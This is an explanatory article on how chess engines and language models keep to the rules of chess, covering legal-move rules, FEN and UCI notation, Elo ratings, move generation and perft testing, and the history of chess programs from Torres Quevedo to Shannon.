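# Chess engines and language models: how game-playing programs keep to the rules

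## Legal moves, chess engines and language models

The strongest chess programs are chess engines, which examine the positions that can follow from the one on the board and usually score each with an evaluation function, a rule or neural network that rates how good a position is for one side. Engines have played only legal moves for decades, and since the late 1990s the best of them have beaten the best human players. Language models, by contrast, are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Their training text includes recorded chess games, and anyone can ask them for a move, but general language models have often answered with illegal ones.

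### What makes a move legal

White and Black move in turn on a board of 64 squares. Letters a to h name the columns (files) and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows (ranks), so every square has a name such as e4. Rooks move along files and ranks, bishops along diagonals, and queens along all of these. Knights jump two squares along a file or rank and one square to the side. The king moves one square. Pawns move forward and capture diagonally, and a pawn that reaches the far rank becomes another piece. A king under attack is in check. A player with no legal move loses by checkmate if in check, and otherwise the game is a draw by stalemate.

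The international chess federation, FIDE (2022), defines a legal move in its *Laws of Chess* as one that meets all the relevant requirements on how the pieces move. One requirement is that a move may not leave the player's own king in check or expose it to check. Judging whether a move is legal therefore requires considering what every enemy piece would attack after the move, as well as how the moving piece is allowed to move.

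The position below comes from the sample game that FIDE prints with its rules on notation. Capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's (N is a knight, since K is the king). Black has just moved a pawn from d7 to d5.

```
8  r n b q k b . r
7  p p p . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . p P . . .
4  . . . Q n . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  P P P . . P P P
1  R N B . K B . R
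   a b c d e f g h
```

White's king on e1 may move to d1 or e2, but not to the empty square d2, because the black knight on e4 attacks it. The diagram is enough to determine this, but not whether some other moves are legal.

In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook goes to the square the king crossed. A player permanently loses the right to castle once the king has moved, and loses it on one side once that side's rook has moved. Castling is temporarily illegal while any piece stands between the king and rook, or while an enemy piece attacks the square where the king starts, crosses or lands. With a bishop on f1, White cannot castle on the king's side. Once the bishop leaves, whether White can castle depends on earlier moves, because a king on e1 and a rook on h1 look the same whether they have never moved or have moved and returned.

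Whether an en passant capture is legal also depends on the previous move. A pawn may advance two squares on its first move, and if it lands beside an enemy pawn, that pawn may capture it as though it had advanced only one. The capture must be made on the very next move. In this position, Black's pawn has just moved from d7 to d5, so White's pawn on e5 may capture it by moving to d6. If the black pawn had come from d6 instead, the same pieces would stand on the same squares, but the capture would be illegal and White would have 44 legal moves instead of 45.

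Applying the rules on draws requires a record that goes further back in the game. A player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. At the fifth occurrence, or after seventy-five such moves by each side, the game is a draw without any claim. These rules end the game or let a player end it, but they don't make any move illegal.

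FIDE's test for "the same position" depends on which moves are legal. The same player must have the move, the same pieces must stand on the same squares, and the possible moves must be the same, so losing a castling right creates a new position even if the pieces are on the same squares. If an en passant capture would expose the capturing player's own king, it is illegal, and a program that records the right to capture anyway may miss a repetition. Stockfish's developers were still fixing a rare fault involving repetition, en passant and pinned pieces (those that cannot leave a line without exposing their king) in version 18 of Stockfish, a leading free engine.

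The game state is all the information required to apply the rules: where the pieces are, whose turn it is, any castling and en passant rights, and the game history needed for the draw rules.

### Writing down positions and moves

Most of the game state fits on one line of text. The usual format is FEN, short for Forsyth-Edwards Notation, and the position above looks like this in it:

`rnbqkb1r/ppp2ppp/8/3pP3/3Qn3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNB1KB1R w KQkq d6 0 6`

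The Chessprogramming wiki's *Forsyth-Edwards Notation* lists six fields, separated by spaces. The first gives the pieces rank by rank from the eighth down to the first, with digits for runs of empty squares. The second gives the side to move, here `w` for White. The third, `KQkq`, means that both players still hold both castling rights, even though neither can castle at this moment. The fourth, `d6`, is the square where a pawn capturing en passant would land. If Black's pawn had come from d6 instead of d7, this field would hold a dash. The fifth counts the plies (moves by one side) since the last capture or pawn move, here zero, and the sixth gives the number of the current move.

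David Forsyth, a Scottish newspaper journalist, devised the system on which FEN is based in the nineteenth century, and Steven Edwards extended it for computers. Edwards also coordinated rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), which defines FEN alongside PGN, a text format for whole games. ChessBase's *FEN Format* points out that FEN does not hold enough information to decide a claim of threefold repetition. A PGN record of the game does, since it lists every move from the start. However, a reader of PGN must replay the moves to find out where the pieces now stand, while FEN gives their positions directly.

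Chess moves have two common notations. In standard algebraic notation, which FIDE recognises for its tournaments, White's en passant capture is written exd6, meaning that the pawn from the e-file captures and lands on d6. Moves by other pieces start with a capital letter, as in Nf3. The notation leaves out the starting square unless two identical pieces could reach the same target, in which case the writer adds a file or rank (Ngf3). A player therefore needs to know the position to write or read a move correctly in this notation.

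Engines mostly use the other notation, which comes from UCI (Universal Chess Interface), a set of commands that pass between an engine and the program displaying the board. It gives only the starting and arrival squares, so exd6 becomes e5d6. Castling is written as a king move, so White castling on the king's side is e1g1. Promoting a pawn to a queen adds a q, as in e7e8q.

### Illegal moves and bad moves

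In the diagram position, castling (e1g1) is illegal. Taking the pawn on d5 with the queen (Qxd5) is legal but terrible, because Black's queen on d8 takes back and White has lost the strongest piece for a pawn.

Under tournament rules, a bad move stands, but after an illegal move the arbiter restores the earlier position and gives the opponent two extra minutes. A second illegal move by the same player loses the game, or draws it if the opponent could not possibly give checkmate. Enforcement among humans also depends on someone noticing. In rapid games where one arbiter watches many boards, an illegal move stands if neither the arbiter nor the opponent objects before the opponent's next move.

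To avoid both errors, a player has to keep track of the game state, work out which moves are legal, and choose well among them. A player can fail at any one of these alone. Someone who has forgotten that the bishop is still on f1 may try to castle. Someone who knows where every piece stands may still overlook the knight and play the king to d2. A player who knows both the position and the rules can still choose Qxd5 through poor judgement.

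The first two failures both produce an illegal move, so a count of illegal moves cannot distinguish them. A legal move also doesn't prove that the player knows the position. Moving the pawn from a2 to a3 is legal in so many positions that a player who suggested it blindly would usually be making a legal move. A mistaken picture of the board can also lead to legal but bad moves, which a legality check will not catch.

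The online leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, from chessbenchllm, ranks language models alongside a program that picks legal moves at random. The program serves as a fixed point of comparison, and in November 2026 it stood halfway down the list. According to the site's list of games, on 5 March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, checkmated the random player in one game and lost another to it by forfeit for illegal moves. The model could evidently find a checkmate, at least against an opponent that put up no resistance, but could not be relied on to follow the rules.

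The code around a language model, its harness, can take over part of this work. If it supplies a FEN line with each request, the model no longer has to reconstruct the position from the moves. If it also supplies a list of the legal moves, the model only has to choose from the list. Two experiments in which a model "played chess" may therefore have involved quite different tasks.

### How an engine and a language model arrive at a move

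An engine starts from an exact game state. Under UCI, the displaying program always sends the position before it requests a search. The engine's move generator lists only the legal moves, so an illegal move is never considered. The engine tries the listed moves on its internal board, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, as far as time allows. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line. The engine works back from these scores, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself, and plays the move with the best outcome. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, and its developers describe it as stronger than any human even on old or cheap machines.

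A language model starts from text, which software cuts into tokens that may be words, parts of words or single characters. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, often but not always the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the text holds the sample game up to Black's fifth move, the model may well continue with exd6, perhaps over two or three tokens, because that move often followed in training games that began the same way. No step checks whether the move is legal. An illegal move is another string of tokens that the model can produce, though ideally with low probability. Even a small probability adds up over a game. If each move has an independent 1% chance of being illegal, a player who makes forty moves has about a one in three chance of making at least one illegal move.

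A reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, can use those steps to list the pieces or check a candidate move against the rules. It also writes the check by next-token prediction, so the check can be wrong too. Training on game records may still give a network some internal representation of the board, but establishing whether it does requires experiments, not just a description of next-token prediction.

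Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* draws the contrast more loosely, saying that engines calculate while language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow the search, much as people do. But Stockfish also relies on learned patterns, since its evaluation function is a neural network trained on billions of positions. The comparison with people is even weaker, because a person at the board can see the pieces and has usually learned the rules explicitly.

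### Ratings and their limits

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the usual formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 91%. For a lead of 626 points, D/400 is 1.565, and 10 to the power −1.565 is about 0.027. The expected score is then 1/1.027, or about 97%. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect some 97 points, and the formula does not say how many of them come from draws.

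After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings move. FIDE (2023) uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for those who have reached 2400.

These numbers are less reliable at large rating gaps. FIDE uses a table based on Elo's assumption that performances are normally distributed. For a gap of 626 points, the table gives the stronger player an expected score of 99%, while the formula gives 97%. That leaves the weaker player one point in a hundred games by the table and about three by the formula. When it updates ratings, FIDE also counts any gap above 400 points as 400 for players rated below 2650. It lifted that cap for the roughly 70 grandmasters rated 2650 or higher, according to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations*. Converting scores to rating gaps gives no definite lead for a player who wins every game,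 so FIDE uses a notional 800 points.

Ratings from different pools of players are not interchangeable. Lichess, a free chess server, uses a newer system called Glicko-2 and starts everyone at 1500. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* rules out direct comparison with other servers or with FIDE, because both the methods and the players differ. Engine lists use another scale. In February 2026, the engine testers at CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 on their list for Fischer random chess, a variant with a shuffled starting position. Magnus Carlsen led FIDE's list of human players in March with 2840, as *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026) reports. Putting the 1,263-point difference into the formula would give a meaningless number, because no games connect the two lists.

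Some projects try to link the rating scales. Computer Chess Index (2026), an engine rating list, runs several of its engines as players on Lichess for this purpose, but still warns that the two scales are not directly comparable. Chessbenchllm sets its scale using a few opponents with fixed ratings, then uses survey data to convert the higher results into FIDE estimates. It sets no minimum, so its weakest language models have ratings below zero, which is harmless because only the differences between ratings matter. In November 2026 its top language model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, had a Lichess-scale rating of 2243 and an estimated FIDE rating of about 2132. After 13 games, the 95% interval for the Lichess-scale rating was 2038 to 2449.

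## How programs came to generate only legal moves, 1912 to today

### The rules in the first chess machines

In 1912, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built the first machine that played chess, and he showed it in Paris in 1914. It played only one ending, with White's king and rook against a person who had only a king. With no pawns and no castling, most of the special rules could never come up. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, White's king started on a8 and the rook on b7, and the black king could start anywhere except on the top two ranks. The machine then followed a fixed procedure that gave one move for each situation, rather than choosing from a list of legal moves. For example, if the black king stood in the same outer zone as the rook (files a to c or f to h), the rook moved away. Torres had arranged the starting squares so that the procedure worked.

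His second machine, from 1920, also checked whether its opponent's moves were legal. According to the Torres Quevedo Museum's *The Chess Player*, a sign lit up after an illegal move, and the third illegal move stopped the game. The museum puts the machine's longest win at 63 moves. These wins involve no pawn moves or captures, so an opponent could have claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule in the longest games.

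In an essay published in 1953, the mathematician Alan Turing treated obeying the rules and playing well as separate problems. A machine that only obeyed the rules would play random legal moves, or tell the user whether a given move was legal. He was sure this was possible, and thought that if nobody had done it, it was "merely because there is something better to do". Since at least 1941 he had been thinking about how a machine might choose its moves, and in 1948 he and the economist David Champernowne devised a set of instructions for this, known as Turochamp. Turing began coding it for the Ferranti Mark I computer in Manchester but never finished, so he carried out the instructions with pencil and paper.

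The published instructions require the operator to consider every possible move and every reply, and to remember, when counting a piece's moves, that the king must not stay in check. The operator had to know the rules of chess already, because the instructions do not explain how a knight moves or when a player may castle.

A game that Turing played this way in 1952 against the computer scientist Alick Glennie shows how separate the two problems are. *Reconstructing Turing's "paper machine"* (Kasparov and Friedel, 2017) describes how the software company ChessBase turned the instructions into a working program in 2004 and found that its moves differed from Turing's in ten places. The first was the opening move, where the instructions give 4.4 points to e3 and 4.2 to e4, which Turing played. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own version and found most of the same differences.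 Turing had evidently skipped some of the arithmetic. But he knew how to play chess, so all 29 of his moves were legal, including castling.

The first chess program that ran on a computer had to contain the rules itself. Dietrich Prinz of Ferranti got it running on the Mark I in November 1951. It solved problems in which White must force checkmate in two moves. To save time, Prinz left out castling, the two-square pawn move, en passant and promotion. The program also did not distinguish checkmate from stalemate, so it might have reported a win where the rules give a draw.

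One of Prinz's routines produced the next possible move, and another tested whether it was legal. The program spent about fifteen minutes on the first problem, going through some 450 possible moves and rejecting about 100 as illegal. To find out whether a knight was giving check, it looked for one on the squares a knight's jump away from the king, a method that move generators still use.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023) describes how the laboratory's scientists simplified chess in 1956 so that their computer, MANIAC, could play it. They shrank the board to 6×6 squares and removed the bishops, castling, en passant and the two-square pawn move. A move still took twelve minutes on average. The programmers estimated that ordinary chess would take two hours per move, and MANIAC ran for only about five hours between breakdowns.

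Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704, which accounts date to 1957 or 1958, could play a full game of ordinary chess against a person. Leaving out a rule matters much more in a full game than in a chess problem. A program that solves problems can ignore castling if neither side can castle in the problem, but in a full game the opponent may castle, and the program then has to recognise the move and put both pieces on the right squares.

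### Storing the board

The simplest way to store a chess position is an array, a numbered row of cells, with one cell per square holding a code for the piece there. Prinz numbered the squares of the first rank from 11 to 18, those of the second from 21 to 28, and so on up to 88. A step to the right adds 1 and a step up the board adds 10. A step off the right edge gives a number ending in 9, which belongs to no square, so a program can detect the edge by arithmetic.

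Most fast engines now use bitboards. A bitboard is a 64-bit number in which each bit stands for one square, and a 1 means that the square has some property, such as holding a white pawn. Twelve bitboards, one for each kind of piece in each colour, record where every piece stands. If a1 is bit 0, b1 is bit 1 and h8 is bit 63, White's eight pawns start on bits 8 to 15, which together make the number 65,280. Shifting that number by eight places moves every pawn forward one square, and combining the result with a bitboard of the empty squares removes the blocked pawns. These two operations handle all eight pawns at once, whereas a program that uses an array would have to check them one by one.

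Turing guessed that an electronic computer would need about a second to count thirty possible moves. An article on CodeProject, a site for programmers, describes a bitboard generator that counts about 1.4 billion moves per second.

The following position is a common test for move generators. It is White's turn.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . p . . . . .
6  . . . p . . . .
5  K P . . . . . r
4  . R . . . p . k
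3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . P . P .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

In FEN, the pieces are `8/2p5/3p4/KP5r/1R3p1k/8/4P1P1/8`. The position also shows how shifting bits can wrap a piece around the board. Black's king on h4 is bit 31. A shift by one place, which normally means a step to the right, takes it to bit 32, which is a5, on the far side of the board, where White's king stands. Generators therefore cancel any shift that would carry a piece over the edge.

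### From piece moves to legal moves

A generator usually starts with pseudo-legal moves, which follow the rules for each piece but, as the Chess Programming Wiki explains, may leave the player's own king in check. For kings and knights, the program can look up the target squares in a table with one entry per square. Rooks, bishops and queens are harder because other pieces can block their lines. A program can follow each line outwards until it meets a piece, or it can look up the reachable squares in a table calculated in advance. How far a rook on b4 can go depends on which of ten squares are occupied: b2, b3, b5, b6, b7 and c4 to g4. Squares at the edge don't matter because no line continues beyond them. The ten squares can be empty or occupied in 1,024 arrangements, and the table can hold the rook's reach for each one.

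White has 16 pseudo-legal moves in the test position. The rook has eight, the pawns on e2 and g2 have two each, the king has three and the pawn on b5 has one. Two of the 16 are illegal, which leaves 14 legal moves. The king cannot move to b6 because Black's pawn on c7 attacks that square. The pawn on b5 cannot move there either, because that would open the fifth rank and expose the king on a5 to Black's rook on h5.

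Programs have two main ways to find pseudo-legal moves that would leave their own king in check. A program can make each move on its internal board, look for an attack on the king, and take the move back. Or it can work out beforehand which moves would leave the king under attack. *Generating Legal Chess Moves Efficiently*, a programmer's account of building a move generator, explains the second method.

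The program generates king moves first. It takes the king off the board, marks every square the enemy attacks, and forbids the king to move to those squares. For example, when a white rook further down the e-file checks a black king on e7, the king can't escape to e8, because the rook would still attack it there. If the king stayed on the board while the program marked squares, it would block the rook's line and e8 would wrongly appear safe.

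Next the program counts the pieces giving check. If there are two, the king must move, because no other move deals with both. If there is one, the player may also capture it or, if it is a rook, bishop or queen, block the check. The generator stores the squares for captures and for blocks in two bitboards and discards any move by another piece that doesn't land on one of those squares. If White plays g2-g3 in the test position, the pawn gives check. Black's king has four legal moves, including capturing that pawn. Black's pawn on f4 also attacks it, but capturing would be illegal because it would open the line between White's rook on b4 and the king.

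The pawn on f4 is pinned. To find pins, the program compares the lines from the king with the lines from enemy rooks, bishops and queens. A friendly piece where two such lines meet is pinned and may move only along the line between the king and the attacker. A pinned knight therefore cannot move at all. White's pawn on b5 in the diagram cannot move either, because it is pinned along its rank and pawns do not move sideways. Other pieces move as usual, within the limits set by any check.

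Move generators handle captures and blocks separately because of en passant. Suppose a white pawn advances two squares to d4 and gives check. A black pawn on e4 can end the check by capturing it en passant, but the capturing pawn lands on d3, which is neither the attacker's square nor a square between the attacker and the king. A generator that tested only where moves end would discard this legal capture.

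*Generating Legal Chess Moves Efficiently* argues that avoiding illegal moves in advance takes less computation than making and taking back every candidate. But engines often abandon a position after trying a few moves, and an engine that tests each move only when its turn comes can then skip the remaining tests. Many programmers combine the two approaches. One contributor to the forum thread *legal or pseudolegal move generator?* (2021) generated almost only legal moves, but left en passant captures and some king moves for a later test because they were slow to check. *Move Generation* (2026) describes how Stockfish has separate generators for captures, quiet moves and escapes from check, and uses whichever the search needs, so it does not always build one complete list. An engine may therefore hold an illegal candidate briefly, as long as it discards the move before choosing one to play.

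### An en passant capture that exposes the king

In the test position, suppose that White moves the pawn from e2 to e4. It lands beside Black's pawn on f4.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . p . . . . .
6  . . . p . . . .
5  K P . . . . . r
4  . R . . P p . k
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . P .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black cannot legally capture en passant here, even though every condition in the previous section holds. Moving the black pawn from f4 to e3 and removing the pawn on e4 would take both pawns off the fourth rank. Nothing would then stand between White's rook on b4 and Black's king on h4, so the capture would leave the king in check.

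The usual search for pins misses this because it looks for a single piece between the king and an attacker, and here two pawns stand on the line. Either pawn can move off the line by itself without exposing the king. Black can legally play f4-f3, for instance, because White's pawn on e4 still blocks the rook. En passant is the only move in chess that leaves a rank with two fewer pieces.

*Generating Legal Chess Moves Efficiently* identifies en passant captures that expose the king to check along its rank as the most likely cause of a bug that a programmer cannot find. To catch these illegal moves, the program tests every en passant capture by removing both pawns and looking along the rank from the king for an enemy rook or queen. En passant captures are so rare that the test adds almost no computing time.

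Black has 16 legal replies to e2-e4: nine rook moves, three king moves and four pawn moves. A generator without the special test lists 17. It makes the same mistake if White plays g2-g4 instead, because f4xg3 would again clear the rank.

### Making and unmaking a move

To look ahead, an engine must make moves on its internal board and take them back. For e2-e4, it moves the pawn, gives the turn to Black, stores e3 as the square for an en passant capture, and resets the count of plies since the last capture or pawn move. The engine clears e3 after any reply by Black, since the right to capture en passant lasts only one move. Some engines store e3 only if an enemy pawn could make the capture.

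When an engine takes back a move, it can easily put a pawn back on e2, but it cannot work out the rest of the earlier game state from the move alone. If it returns a rook from h3 to h1, for example, the move does not show whether White could castle on that side before the rook left. A capturing move in UCI notation also does not show which piece was captured. Engines therefore save the captured piece, the castling rights, the en passant square and the ply count before each move, and restore them when they take it back. Some copy the entire position instead.

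A program must update castling rights when a king or rook moves, and also when a rook is captured on its starting square. Castling is legal only with the original rook. If the program ignores the capture and checks only that a white rook stands on h1, White could lose the original rook there, bring the other rook to h1, and still be allowed to castle with it.

### Counting moves with perft

Programmers test all of this with perft, short for performance test. It counts every legal sequence of moves of a given length. Write P(s, n) for the number of sequences of n plies from game state s. Then

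P(s, 0) = 1

P(s, n) = the sum of P(s after m, n − 1) over every legal move m in s

The program counts all the sequences and compares the total with a known value. The test doesn't use an evaluation function, so the total is either right or wrong. *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply*, an entry in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the counts from the starting position and shows when some features of the game first become possible.

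| Plies | Legal sequences | First possible at this length |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 20 | |
| 2 | 400 | |
| 3 | 8,902 | captures, checks |
| 4 | 197,281 | replies to check, checkmate |
| 5 | 4,865,609 | en passant |
| 6 | 119,060,324 | |
| 7 | 3,195,901,860 | castling |
| 8 | 84,998,978,956 | |
| 9 | 2,439,530,234,167 | promotion |

White has twenty possible first moves, sixteen by pawns and four by knights. Black has the same twenty replies to each, which makes 400 sequences of two plies. The count at three plies exceeds 20 × 400 because the first moves have opened lines for bishops and queens. Eight of the four-ply sequences end in checkmate and can't be continued.

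A move generator that lets players ignore check still gives the correct counts for the first three plies, so a serious error can go unnoticed. An older sequence by Thompson, in *Number of chess games with n plies (another version)*, begins with the same 20, 400 and 8,902 but then gives 197,742, which is 461 too many. A later comment on the entry explains that the early values match the number of games if players may ignore check and even capture the king. White can first give check on the third ply, for example by moving a bishop to b5 after Black has moved the d-pawn, so Black's first chance to ignore check comes on the fourth.

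For the same reason, a program that cannot castle or promote can still get the six-ply count exactly right. Longer counts from the starting position would reveal the error, but they grow by a factor of roughly 25 to 30 with each ply, so programmers usually choose other positions where the difficult moves are available immediately. In the test position above, two plies are enough to reveal that the special en passant test is missing. White has 14 moves, and Black has a total of 191 replies to them, but a generator without the test counts 193.

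If the total is wrong, the programmer can split it by first move. Here twelve of the fourteen subtotals would be right. The subtotals for e2-e4 and g2-g4 would each be one too high, which leads the programmer to the faulty captures.

Nobody has a formula for the correct totals, so people trust them when separate programs agree. According to the OEIS entry, Paul Byrne supplied the twelve-ply count in 2006 and S. J. Edwards verified it in 2011. By 2022 the list reached fifteen plies, with about 2 × 10^21 sequences.

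### Why a generated list keeps an engine legal

A chess engine picks its move from a list produced by its move generator. If every move on that list is legal in the current position, the engine's move will be legal, however bad it is. For example, if the signs in its evaluation function were reversed, the engine would favor losing moves, but they would all still be legal.

*Chess Move Compression* uses the same idea to store games in little space. If a position has 32 legal moves, a program can number them and record the move played as its number, which takes five bits. Every number stands for a legal move, so an illegal move cannot be recorded, provided that the program reading the file generates the same list in the same order. Text notation is less restrictive. UCI can express 4,032 pairs of different squares, even without promotions, but only 20 of them are legal moves at the start of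 a game.

The argument holds only if the generator's code is correct, the engine's internal game state matches the actual game, and the code can handle the starting position. It also covers only moves that come from the list. Engines save time by storing good moves from earlier in the search and looking them up by a short key for the position. Two positions can occasionally have the same key, and a move stored for one may be illegal in the other, so an engine has to test a stored move before using it.

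A program can play legally even if G(s) omits some legal moves. For example, a program that never castles breaks no rule. But an incomplete list causes other problems, because engines also treat an empty list as checkmate or stalemate.

### When the code is wrong

Some programs omit rules on purpose. David Horne's *1K ZX Chess* (1982), for a home computer with one kilobyte of memory, had no castling, en passant or promotion. Leaving out the first two limits the player's choices, but the remaining moves are still legal. Promotion, however, is compulsory, so a program that leaves a pawn on the last rank has made an illegal move.

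Some move generators described as "legal" are unfinished. The *Legal move generator* documentation for ChessEngine, a hobby project, describes a function for "legal" pawn moves that does not handle promotion. The project's overview adds that the generators for individual pieces do not deal with a king that is already in check. The author planned to add that later.

Errors also survive testing in mature programs. Martin Bryant had rewritten his engine Colossus to use bitboards and regularly checked it against published perft counts. In *You gotta love Perft... just not too much!*, he recounts that in July 2019 he gave it a position with a known checkmate in 89 moves, and Colossus announced mate in eight. He followed its moves to the final position, where a queen was giving check along the first rank to a black king on c1. Black could block the check by moving a pawn from d2 to d1 and promoting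 it to any of four pieces. Colossus generated none of those four moves, so it found no legal reply and treated the check as checkmate.

The bug affected only a black pawn that promoted while blocking a check, and Bryant's tests had not exposed it despite covering hundreds of billions of positions. Colossus had missed legal moves rather than played an illegal one, but that was enough to make its evaluation of the position badly wrong.

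The programmers who replied disagreed about better tests. Uri Blass suggested adding up short perft counts over the positions in a large collection of games, because nobody can think of every unusual case in advance. For example, two pieces moving like rooks can give check at the same time when a pawn captures on h8, becomes a queen, and gives check along the rank while uncovering a rook's check along the file. Blass had once believed this was impossible. Martin Sedlak preferred a few artificial positions built around known difficulties, reckoning that 99.9% of positions from real games would test nothing unusual. Blass's method seems better at finding errors that nobody has thought of, and Sedlak's is quick enough to run after every change to the code. Blass was willing to use both.

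Perft catches many faults. In the thread *kiwipete perft position*, the developer of an engine called Skipper tested it on a position crowded with black rooks. Skipper counted 265,703 sequences of four plies, while Stockfish counted 266,260. The developer suspected the castling code, which assigned rights by a number given to each rook, and decided to rewrite it to record only whether each side could castle short or long.

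### When the position is wrong

A correct move generator produces the legal moves for the game state it receives. If the program running the game sends the wrong castling rights, the engine may castle illegally even though its own code is correct.

An engine can also apply the wrong rules if it isn't told which variant it is playing. In Fischer random chess, or Chess960, the king and rooks start on varying squares, so castling works differently. In May 2020 a contributor to *Chess960 / Fischer Random Perft Wiki Results* (2020) found that Stockfish 11 disagreed with published counts for the variant. Joerg Oster replied that the user had not told Stockfish that the positions came from Chess960. Another engine programmer partly blamed Stockfish's castling code, which he called clumsy. His own engine, Demolito, needs no such instruction because it treats ordinary chess as one of the variant's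 starting positions.

Invalid starting positions cause subtler problems, because programmers rely on facts that hold in every real game. Torres's machine relied on such a fact when it restricted where the black king could start. The en passant test described earlier does too, because it looks for attackers only along the rank. That test fails on the following position, from the thread *A few positions to test movegen*. White is to move, and the FEN record allows an en passant capture on d6.

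```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . b k .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . P p . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . K . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

If White captures en passant from c5 to d6, Black's pawn is removed from d5 and the bishop on f7 attacks White's king on b3, so the capture is illegal. A contributor ran the counting program JetChess on this position and found that its totals matched another program's only if he left out the results for that capture.

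No game can reach this position, however. The black pawn must have just come from d7. While it stood there, d5 was empty and the bishop already attacked White's king, so White must have ended the previous turn in check, which is illegal. A generator that looks only along the rank gets this position wrong, but it is correct for every position that can arise in play. Whether that is a bug depends on the program's purpose. An engine that only plays games from the normal starting position will never reach such a position, but an analysis program that accepts any position a user types in may need the fuller test. Some engines reject positions that cannot occur, while others search them anyway.

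### The interface as arbiter

In a match between two engines, a third program, the interface, usually runs the game. It keeps the official game state, which the engines never change directly, and has its own move generator. When an engine sends a move such as e2e4, the interface looks for it among the legal moves. If the move is there, the interface plays it, checks for checkmate, stalemate and draws, and sends the new position to the other engine. If not, the engine that sent the move normally forfeits the game.

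Generating legal moves needs no skill at chess, and programmers can get the rules from ready-made libraries. According to the documentation of chessIO's *Game.Chess*, the library deliberately contains no search or evaluation. It reads positions, lists moves, tests whether a move is legal and carries it out. chessops' *Move generation*, which describes another library, gives the example of a black pawn capturing en passant from d4 to e3. In UCI notation this is d4e3, with nothing to mark it as en passant, so the library has to recognise from the position that the move is legal and that White's pawn on e4 must be removed.

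A separate arbiter also catches errors other than illegal moves. If Colossus had played the queen check that it mistook for checkmate, a correct interface would have found Black's four promotions and let the game continue. If Colossus had been playing Black, the same bug would have left it with no move to send, and it would have lost a game it could legally have continued. The interface can also be wrong. If it rejects a legal en passant capture, the engine that played correctly loses. When the two programs disagree, at least one has an error, but the programmer still has to check the position against the rules to find out which. If both use the same library, they may share a mistake and never disagree about it.

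## Looking ahead by search, from Shannon's plan to the defeat of world champions, 1950–2006

### Shannon's plan

A program that can list the legal moves still has to choose one. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked out how a computer could choose. He thought a machine that merely played legal chess would be trivial to build and one that played perfectly would be impractical, so he aimed for the level of a good human player. He also played a few games against random legal moves and usually won by checkmate in four or five moves.

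In principle, a machine could play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards to find whether each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw when both sides play their best. Shannon estimated that there are about 30 legal moves per position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. Forty such pairs give 1,000^40, or 10^120, lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years, though his own figures give about 10^106. Storing the right move for every position instead would take about 10^43 entries.

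A practical program therefore has to stop before the end of the game and estimate who stands better. Shannon offered this evaluation function as an illustration:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Here Δ means White's number minus Black's, and K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count weak pawns that are doubled, backward and isolated, respectively. M counts legal moves, and having ten more than the opponent is worth as much as an extra pawn. The formula accounts for checkmate by giving the king 200 points, which outweighs everything else. Shannon called the last two coefficients rough estimates, and thought that any principle of chess probably has counterexamples.

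The program must then allow for the opponent's replies. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, with positive numbers favouring White. The last column below matches one of Shannon's examples, but the individual scores are invented.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score after Black's best reply |
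|---|---|---:|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +9, 0 | −7 |
| C | +5, −6, +3 | −6 |

Black picks the lowest score in each row, and White picks row A, where that lowest score is highest. Move B could lead to the best position in the table, at +9, but Black would not allow it. A deeper search uses the same method, called minimax. The program works back from the final positions, taking the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White does.

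### A fixed depth, or only the plausible moves

Shannon described two ways to decide which lines to examine. A type A program follows every line to the same depth. He expected it to be slow, because three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions. At one microsecond per position, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move.

He also expected it to play badly, because a search to a fixed depth often stops in the middle of an exchange. In the sample position from the first section, White's queen can take a pawn on d5. A program that looked only one ply ahead would give the capture a material score of +1. One ply later, Black's queen takes White's and the score is −8. Looking two plies ahead solves this case, but the program can then make the same error with an exchange that starts on the second ply.

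A type B program would follow forcing lines until the position was quiet and examine only moves that seemed worth exploring. Shannon took this idea partly from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. In one experiment, a master considered 16 lines and only 44 positions. But Shannon warned that a program must not discard moves just because they look bad at first. Putting a piece where the opponent can take it, for example, is often very strong.

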